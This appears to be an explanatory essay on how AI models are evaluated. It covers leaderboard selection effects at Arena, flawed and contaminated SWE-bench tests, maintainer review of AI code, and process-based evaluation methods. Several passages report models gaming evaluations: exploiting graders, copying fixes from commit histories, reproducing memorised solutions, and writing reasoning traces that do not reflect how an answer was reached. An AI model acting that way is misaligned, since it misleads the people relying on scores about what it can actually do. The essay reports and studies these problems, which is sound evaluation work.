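Arena has since changed many of its rules. In May 2025, LMArena promised to list retired models publicly and to mark a rating "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a similar "preliminary" label has applied since September 2025 to any model tested anonymously before its release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who list a model shortly before its release to confirm in writing that they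 will release the same one. If they don't, Arena removes the model.

These rules address the Llama 4 problem fairly well, but they only partly correct for luck. If the best of ten versions scores 15 points too high by chance after 1,000 votes, and the site pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the overstatement falls to about 5 points, but by then the press has already reported the launch-day ranking.

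The main criticism of private testing still applies. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several versions of an unreleased model, sets no fixed limit, and provides for sharing the results privately, so readers can't tell whether a rating belongs to the only version tested or the best of 30. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to improve their models, so those who test more can learn more about what its voters ask. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in the 2026 versions it mentions only "a fraction" of the platform's data.

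### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A score is informative when high scores mostly come from ability. Once people are rewarded for the score itself, they look for every way to raise it, including ways that have nothing to do with ability. For example, ArenaHard's results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, which is why Singh and colleagues used it. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts, which could improve more on ArenaHard than with human voters. Models can also raise scores by exploiting the grader during a test, without their developers choosing to do so.

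Developers have a strong incentive to submit many versions of a model to Arena because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. A company that submits only one version will look worse than an equally good competitor that submits 20, so even a developer that dislikes the practice has a reason to adopt it.

Investors add to the pressure. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) explained why the venture capital firm a16z had invested in the site. He argued that businesses won't rely on systems evaluated by their own creators, and that Arena's tests had become a de facto standard. Outside evaluation is needed, but as a site becomes the standard, developers gain more from tuning models to it, and the site's investors profit from its importance.

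Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service, launched in September 2025, charges customers by usage and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The company promised in its announcement of the service, LMArena's *New Product*, to evaluate all models by the same method with no preferential treatment. There is no evidence that it sells rankings, but the limit of about three simultaneous private versions that Singh and colleagues proposed might now reduce its revenue.

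Makers of conventional benchmarks have similar conflicts of interest. Writing hard questions is expensive, and AI developers are among those most willing to pay for it, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. Even if OpenAI never trains on the problems it has access to, it could use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kind of mathematics to train its models on, which its competitors couldn't do. Scale AI, which helped to build Humanity's Last Exam, also helps developers refine their models, so the companies it tests are also potential customers.

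### What would help?

Independent testing removes the developer's control over the setup and over which results to publish. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of over 25% on FrontierMath for an early version of its o3 model. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a better setup or a different selection of problems. But an independent tester can't tell whether a developer chose the released version because it did well on the same public benchmark. Independent testers also need good rules about what they publish, as Arena shows.

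Preregistration, common in medical trials, would require a developer to state the model version, setup, number of attempts and list of benchmarks before testing, and then publish every result. It fails if the developer can run the test privately first. Once Arena begins testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the site always releases the score. Singh and colleagues want the same rule for private versions, but that might discourage developers from seeking useful early feedback. A milder rule would be to publish only the number of versions tested, so that readers could estimate how much luck might have contributed to the score.

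If developers published the cost of running each test, readers would see which gains came from extra computation. In the voting example above, a reader who saw that raising the score from 60% to 85% cost 25 times as much could decide whether the improvement was worth the money.

Confidence intervals discourage people from reading too much into small leads. Arena now shows the best and worst rank that each model could have given the intervals. But if someone selected a score because it was high, an ordinary interval around it is centred too high. With 27 equally good versions, the interval would miss the true score half the time. Xu and colleagues propose a correction that repeatedly resamples the benchmark's tasks to estimate how much ranking inflates the scores. It assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can't account for versions that a developer tested but never disclosed.

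A simpler solution is to choose the version using one set of questions and report its score on another. Arena could do this easily by discarding a model's pre-release votes when it launches, because new votes arrive every day. The published rating would then not benefit from lucky early votes, although it would still favour models tuned to what Arena's voters like.

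## What did the SWE-bench coding tests measure?

From 2024 to 2026, the standard evidence that a new model could program was its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and told other developers to stop reporting it in February 2026. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. In both benchmarks, some tests understated models' ability by failing correct code, while others overstated it by passing code that was incomplete or that a model may have remembered from its training data.

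### How a bug report becomes a test item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Users of a project report bugs or request features there in posts called *issues*. Someone who has written a solution submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that often comes with new tests. If the maintainers approve, they merge the change into the project.

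The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests or the human solution. The grader runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the model solved the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

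Most of the later problems with SWE-bench came from reusing the projects' own tests. Programmers add tests to a pull request to check their own solution, but SWE-bench used those tests to judge any solution a model produced.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items when the researchers gave it a few files picked by a simple search. It solved 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, so part of its difficulty was finding the right place in the code. Developers soon built software that let models search the code, edit files and run programs, and by August 2024 the best systems solved 20%. The software around a model, often called a scaffold, greatly affected its score. On an easier 300-item subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

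### The 2024 clean-up

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a test that underestimated them was a safety problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of such a test from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the option work, but the hidden test required a warning that the option was being retired, in the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the model had no access to.

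To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to fail valid solutions. OpenAI removed an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the items failed the review. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could.

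GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of quick fixes, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests the original included many items that no model could fairly be expected to solve.

The clean-up also narrowed what the benchmark measured, because it removed vague requests, which are a normal part of a programmer's job. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that reviewers estimated an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The 39% they expected to take less than 15 minutes required changing five lines on average. About 87% of the tasks were bug fixes, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would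 be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. It would be much weaker evidence that models can design a new system or work in a company's private code.

### The February 2026 audit

Between about August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The models might have been struggling with the hardest remaining tasks, or faulty tests might have been limiting their scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

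They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 items, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 items, so the true share could be higher. Probably few of those 362 have tests that fail correct code, since o3 had passed them reliably.

Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that 25 to 50 of the items (5–10%) were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 items that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved items gave an error rate of about 6%, and including items that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%. OpenAI found a higher rate of flaws among a larger group of items. It also used more reviewers per item, which gave it more chances to spot a hidden requirement. But whether a requirement is unfair or merely unstated is partly a matter of judgment, and Brand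 and Denain thought that even their 10% estimate came from strict criteria.

If all 82 items were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A model at 80.9% could then gain at most 2.7 points, and its score would be about 16 points lower than its success rate on the solvable items.

### A test that is too narrow and one that is too wide

About 49 of the 82 items had *narrow* tests, which require one particular way of writing the solution. In the item pylint-4551, a user asks for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to show type hints, the notes programmers add to indicate what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who made this change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams show exactly what the user asked for, but if its solution has no function with that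 name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

Another 26 or so had *wide* tests, which check for things the task description leaves out. The item sympy-18199 concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod`. This function looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it. In the user's example *a* is 289, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, it leaves a remainder of 0, and so does 0⁵. The repair looks small. But the human pull request fixed three separate issues at once, and its summary also announced support for moduli that are not prime. The model sees only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's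 runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Both kinds of flaw lower a competent model's score. They also favor a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can reproduce the helper function's name or the programmer's other changes.

### Did models remember the fixes?

OpenAI first noticed signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django item, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, then decided to implement it.

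OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every item in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to find prompts that drew out memorized details. All three reproduced material from some items. In the strongest example OpenAI published, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a Django item and reproduced the problem description and the exact change to the rule for valid usernames. The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model recalled several lines, including a comment, that the human fix had deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the solution.

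This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the fixes, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from having seen them. OpenAI didn't say how many items each model could reproduce, and a model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out on its own.

Later scores make it more plausible that hidden knowledge contributed a lot. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table in R&D World (2026). That leaves about 22 items unsolved, so if OpenAI's count of 82 flawed items is right, the model solved at least about 60 of them. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements from the style of each project, or some of the items may have been fairer than OpenAI judged. Any model that scores above 83.6% must have passed some tests that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly,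 so scoring 95% rather than 90% is poor evidence of better programming.

OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. The audit alone doesn't establish that, because a model can improve at both programming and recall at the same time. OpenAI also had a competitive interest in the question, as Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. The examples of faulty tests are still credible, because anyone can check them against the original pull requests.

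### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software projects require more of a change than that it pass the tests. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 items. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, without being told who or what had written it.

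Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that maintainers accepted its changes at half the rate for the human fixes. Every human fix had passed the tests, so the benchmark scores needed no adjustment.

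On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). METR summarises this by saying that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the items, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

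The 68% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 47 fixes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and across that range the gap would be about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains substantial even at the low end.

Some of the rejected changes had passed every test but didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the benchmark counted faulty work as correct. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect, but a test suite can't detect that difference.

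METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise. A human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and submits a better version, and an agent might also do better if it were given comments or told the project's conventions beforehand. The study shows that someone who read a score of 60% as "this model can close 60% of our issues without help" would have been badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code.

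METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the tests could also exaggerate the gap. When METR checked 27 items, it found only one where the tests had failed a valid change, and correcting for that case made little difference to the results. Finding only one seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 82 flawed items, but METR's sample was small and not random, and a flawed test can still fail a change that deserves to fail.

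METR also converted both measures into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the benchmark's tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks take longer than an hour. By the maintainers' decisions, the horizon still grew from about 2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least some of the progress up to September 2025 was real. It is unclear whether acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, because the answer depended on which models were included.

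### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI had designed the replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro*, to avoid these faults. Its 1,865 items come from 41 projects, and the human solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 items needed changes to only one or two lines.

The researchers used three sets of items to guard against contamination. The public set has 731 items from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, which the researchers hoped would discourage companies from training on it. Another 858 items stay private so that researchers can later check for overfitting, and the last 276 come from start-ups' private code. To address narrow and wide tests, people rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the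 tests would call.

When SWE-Bench Pro launched in September 2025, models that scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified did far worse on its public set. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1. On the start-ups' private code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Opus 4.1 17.8%. These scores may be lower because models depend on familiarity with public projects, or because the start-ups' tasks are harder.

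Developers adopted SWE-Bench Pro quickly. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the benchmark, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that models were nearing the ceiling of earlier tests. Within eight months, the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Some of that rise came from the test setup. Deng and colleagues list 41.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, nearly twice its launch score.

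In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the 731 public items and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 items. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged items, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged item. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken items (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and retracted its recommendation.

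Despite the added requirements, overly strict tests and missing information were again among the main flaws, and some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws lead scores to understate ability. *Low-coverage* tests lead scores to overstate it, because they check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

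*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable items at 15–24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's results, which come to roughly 23% or 25% without the low-coverage items. It also means that the top score of 80.3% was higher than an honest solver with no hidden knowledge would be likely to get. That score leaves 144 items unsolved, but OpenAI's two counts imply that at least 170 are broken in ways that should make them hard to pass.

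The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change. A score obtained that way reflects an ability to find the answer, which the benchmark was never meant to measure.

### What do developers use now?

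No single benchmark had replaced SWE-bench by late 2026. In mid-2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* compared new models on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index and Terminal-Bench 3.0.

The team that built the original SWE-bench has moved on to different kinds of task. In its ProgramBench, listed on the SWE-bench site in May 2026, models must write whole programs from scratch.

The newer tests deal with unstated requirements in different ways. Terminal-Bench 4.0 states almost every requirement in the prompt. In one task, the model must speed up part of a graph library, and the prompt explains what the hidden grader will check, including the required 5,000-fold speed-up. This is fair to the model, but few real requests are so complete. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses short, natural instructions, and an AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution. The model can therefore use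 any function names, but its score depends on how well the agent writes tests.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, comes closest to testing what METR asked, which is whether a maintainer would accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, so the developers did not assume the merged change was right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, which leaves plenty of room to distinguish better models. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

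Some of its criteria deliberately test for things the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model has to fix both. This resembles the wide test in the SymPy item, where nothing in the issue pointed to the other two problems. Here, though, a careful programmer could find the second bug by reading the code. Deciding what a programmer should be able to infer takes expert judgment, which is one reason these tasks are so expensive to write.

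Developers also report results on private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it announced a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, without describing how it had built or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but nobody outside the company can check them for narrow tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published score should come with an audit trail that covers how people reviewed the items, what unstated requirements the tests impose and how models score on the cleanest subset. OpenAI's two audits did not meet this standard because the company did not publish its verdict on each item. With those verdicts, anyone could have recalculated the old scores on the sound items alone and seen how much of the apparent progress remained.

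## Why examine how an answer was reached, and not only whether it is right?

On SWE-bench Verified, a model that reproduced a fix memorized from GitHub got the same credit as one that worked out the fix. The difference matters to someone with a new bug, which has no published fix to memorize.

The general argument for process-based evaluation is that different procedures can give the same answers on a finite test, but will give different answers in some cases outside it. Predicting what a system will do in those cases therefore requires evidence about which procedure it uses.

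Suppose someone gives a machine the numbers 0 and 2 and gets back 0 and 4. The machine may be doubling or squaring. Given a 3, it will return 6 if it doubles and 9 if it squares. Testing more numbers would settle this question, but it would never rule out every alternative. If the intended rule is *f* and the test contains the numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$, then the rule

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

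gives the same answers as *f* on the whole test, because one of the brackets is zero for every tested number. On any other number, *g* can give any answer at all, depending on the value of *c*.

Nobody expects a real system to follow such a contrived rule, but that expectation is a belief about how the system reaches its answers. A language model could quite plausibly score well without real ability, for example by remembering answers, being good at multiple choice, or copying solutions from a project's history.

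If new cases are drawn at random from the same population as the test items, the score predicts the average result on them, whatever procedure produced the answers. Evidence about the procedure becomes necessary when the new cases come from a different population.

### Clever Hans

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story for AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference.

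Observers first suspected the trainer of giving Hans the answers, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away. A German study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under conditions where a horse that could calculate would behave differently from one that watched people.

| Condition | If Hans calculates | If Hans reads the questioner's face | What happened |
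|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer is absent | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| The questioner doesn't know the answer | Succeeds | Fails | Failed |
| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Succeeds | Fails | Failed |

Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. These changes were unintentional, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

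Testing Hans without his trainer ruled out one kind of fraud, but it couldn't show which of the two explanations in the table was right. A thousand more sums from people who knew the answers would only have measured his success rate more precisely. Pfungst couldn't look inside the horse, but he worked out how Hans did it from the hoof taps by choosing conditions that could distinguish the two explanations.

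### Lessons from research on infants

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study animals and babies, and offers six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, run controls for alternative explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results. The tendency to see human qualities is hard to resist, as when people think a monkey is smiling happily but it is actually terrified.

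Mitchell considers controls the most important and most neglected principle in AI. A long dispute over research on infants shows how much work controls can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a "helper" pushed it up, and in another a "hinderer" pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

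In 2012 another team, led by Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helper scenes. They repeated the experiment with the bounce in the helper scene, the hinderer scene, or both. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had it, they chose each character about half the time. The lead researcher of the original study replied in 2015 that small changes in the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

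The original researchers had been careful, but a control rules out only the alternative it was designed for, and nobody had thought of the bounce. The debate took 17 years, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Unlike researchers who study infants, AI evaluators can run thousands of controls on the same model in a day and reuse them on the next one. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic's rewritten mathematics problems moved much faster, with a detailed reanalysis within two years.

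Examining how an answer was reached can also reveal ability that isn't reflected in the score. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists think younger babies do know this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. Hu and Frank found something similar in small language models in 2024. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when the researchers asked them to judge grammaticality.

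Errors can also give clues about how a model reaches its answers. One study that Mitchell cites found that GPT-4 was more likely to fail when the correct answer was improbable text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This makes sense for a model trained to predict text, but a single accuracy figure would not have shown it.

### Psychology after behaviourism

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) compares AI evaluation to psychology under behaviourism. From John Watson's 1913 manifesto until the late 1950s, behaviourists held that only observable behaviour counted as scientific evidence. Konigsberg traces a similar restriction in AI to Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked whether a person could tell a machine's conversation from a human's.

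Psychologists later found ways to study how people reach their answers. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs". They could not have memorised the plural of a word that didn't exist, so they must have applied a rule. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles. The time people took rose by about one second for every 60 degrees between the drawings. This suggested that people were turning one of the objects in their minds at a steady speed, which a record of right and wrong answers would not have shown.

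Behaviour can be evidence of which mechanism produced an answer when competing theories predict different results, as they did for the word "wugs" and the time taken to answer. Konigsberg's conclusion that behavioural evaluation cannot show the mechanism, even in principle, is therefore too strong. Some of Konigsberg's own proposals, such as altering questions and testing whether a skill carries over to a new subject, also use only a model's answers. The argument works better against the narrower practice of counting correct answers on a fixed list of questions and calling the total "reasoning".

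Turing replied to critics that we can't see into other people's minds either. Konigsberg answers that with people we have more evidence than their behaviour, including a shared biology and a similar childhood. When a student passes a medical exam, this background helps us judge what else the student can probably do. We know much less about what else a model with the same mark can do.

### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

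*Measuring AI Reasoning*, the May 2026 paper by Nwadike and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to get an answer right. *Memorisation* is reproducing text almost exactly as the model saw it. *Comprehension*, in the paper's unusually narrow sense, is answering from learned associations without working through steps. *Reasoning* is searching through intermediate steps.

Their examples come from existing benchmarks. One question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a reader can't work out without knowing the term "appeal to ignorance". In another, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a simple association between "people" and "populated" is enough to find the answer, "populated areas". In a third, a study has found that an education programme helped the children who took part, and someone concludes that it would help all children. The correct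 option points out that many of the participants had already received other education. To find it, a reader has to consider what each option would mean for the argument.

The three categories describe ways of answering, so a model might answer any question without reasoning about it. Nwadike and colleagues write that a model can't answer the third question through memorisation and comprehension alone, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that it may have seen that question or thousands like it.

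They therefore recommend evaluating reasoning traces for two properties. *Faithfulness* is how far a trace reflects what the model relied on, and *soundness*, which they call validity, is whether the steps are correct. A trace is sound but unfaithful if the model remembers an answer and then writes a correct proof of it, and faithful but unsound if the model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and builds its answer on it. An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes, and soundness by checking the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

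### Does a model have to write its reasoning down?

Nwadike and colleagues prefer written traces partly because they think a model can do only limited reasoning without writing. They define reasoning as a search that starts from a problem *x* and moves through a series of states:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \qquad s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$$

The choice of each step $f_t$ depends on the state reached so far, and the search ends when the state meets a stopping condition. The number of steps therefore can't be fixed in advance.

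A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token in a *forward pass*, a single run through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues cite mathematical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, which found that a single pass has limited power, so it isn't generally expected to handle computations that need more successive steps as the input grows. An idealised model that can write intermediate results and read them back can carry out as many steps as it writes.

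This limit describes what happens as problems keep growing, so we can infer little from it about a problem of a given size. Suppose there are 1,000 numbered boxes, and each contains the number of a box. The task is to start at box 17 and follow the numbers until reaching a box that contains its own number. Each step depends on the one before, and nobody can tell in advance when the search will end. A network that followed one link per layer might need 999 layers.

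A much faster method is for one layer to work out, for all the boxes at once, where two links lead. The next layer can combine those results to find where four links lead, and the next eight. Ten layers cover 1,024 links, and 20 are enough for a million boxes. Going past the end does no harm, because the last box leads back to itself. Training might not produce a network that does this, and some tasks have no known shortcut, but the example shows that a fixed number of layers can be enough for quite a long search.

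The definition is also too strict to apply literally. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on the number of steps rules out search. By that standard, neither a model with a maximum output length nor a student with an hour to finish an exam can search.

Their theoretical argument gives a good reason to expect written steps to help with long problems. It doesn't show that a model that answers a benchmark question immediately hasn't reasoned, or that a written trace contains all the reasoning behind an answer. Their better argument for traces is practical. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal activity of leading models, but they can read the text these models produce.

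### Kinds of process evidence

A written trace is one of several sources of evidence, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variation | Changes one feature of a question and compares the answers | Tests only the alternatives that someone has thought of |
| Stated rules | Asks the model which rule it applied | The model may not have used that rule |
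| Written steps | Checks the reasoning trace | The answer may not depend on the steps |
| Action logs | Reads or replays what an agent did | The log may not show why the agent did it |
| Internal activity | Measures or disables parts of the network | Requires access to the model, and the results are hard to interpret |

Konigsberg points out that a reasoning trace is itself an output, so a model can learn to write convincing steps just as it can learn to give convincing answers. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is therefore valuable. If a model states a rule, writes steps that follow it, and still succeeds when the evaluator changes details irrelevant to the rule, it is much less likely to have guessed or memorised the answer.

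### Changing one thing at a time

Controlled variation is the most widely available of these methods because it needs only the model's answers. In 2023, a paper reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy tests it was given. In one test, the string *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *pqrs* in the same way. The expected answer is *pqrt*, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

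Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-3 and later GPT models the same kind of problem, but with an altered alphabet written out in the prompt. Some versions swapped a few letters, and others replaced letters with symbols such as %. If *e* and *m* swap places, for example, the alphabet begins *a, b, c, d, m*. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *bcd* should change to *bcm*, but a solver who relies on the familiar alphabet will answer *bce*. Both approaches give the same answer to the ordinary problem, so only the altered version shows which one a solver used.

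People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the GPT models did much worse. Testing people as well was important because it showed that the new problems were not simply harder for everyone. The result is good evidence that those models' skill at analogies was narrower than the original scores suggested, but it can't be assumed to apply to the models of 2026.

The cause of the drop is less certain, because an altered alphabet also makes the solver keep track of an unfamiliar sequence. A model could understand the analogy and still lose its place, which would be a problem of performance rather than competence. Researchers can test for this by asking the model for the next letter in the altered alphabet, without any analogy. If the model gets that right and still fails the analogy, losing its place is a less likely explanation.

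Konigsberg's main example is a 2023 study in which Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions, which Konigsberg considers inconsistent with genuine reasoning. The drop does show that the models were sensitive to something that should not matter. But nearly every number in a school problem has a purpose, and a model may have tried to use the extra one because it wrongly assumed the same of it. Someone who reasons can also make that mistake.

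### Repeating a question and rewording it

A model can give different answers to the same question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore distinguishes *sampling stability*, which is how consistent a model is when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, from *perturbation stability*, which is how consistent it is when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

To understand a model's mistakes, an evaluator needs to measure both whether its answers are right and how it reached them. For example, three models might each answer 97% of individual questions correctly on a test where every question comes in four versions.

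| Pattern of mistakes | Share of families with all four versions right | Chance that a failed prompt fails again |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips on 3% of attempts | 89% | 3% |
| Always fails one particular version in 12% of families | 88% | 100% |
| Always fails all four versions in 3% of families | 97% | 100% |

The model with random slips and the one that fails particular versions look almost the same in the middle column, but repeating the failed prompts tells them apart. Asking three times and taking the majority answer corrects most random slips, but it doesn't help with a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

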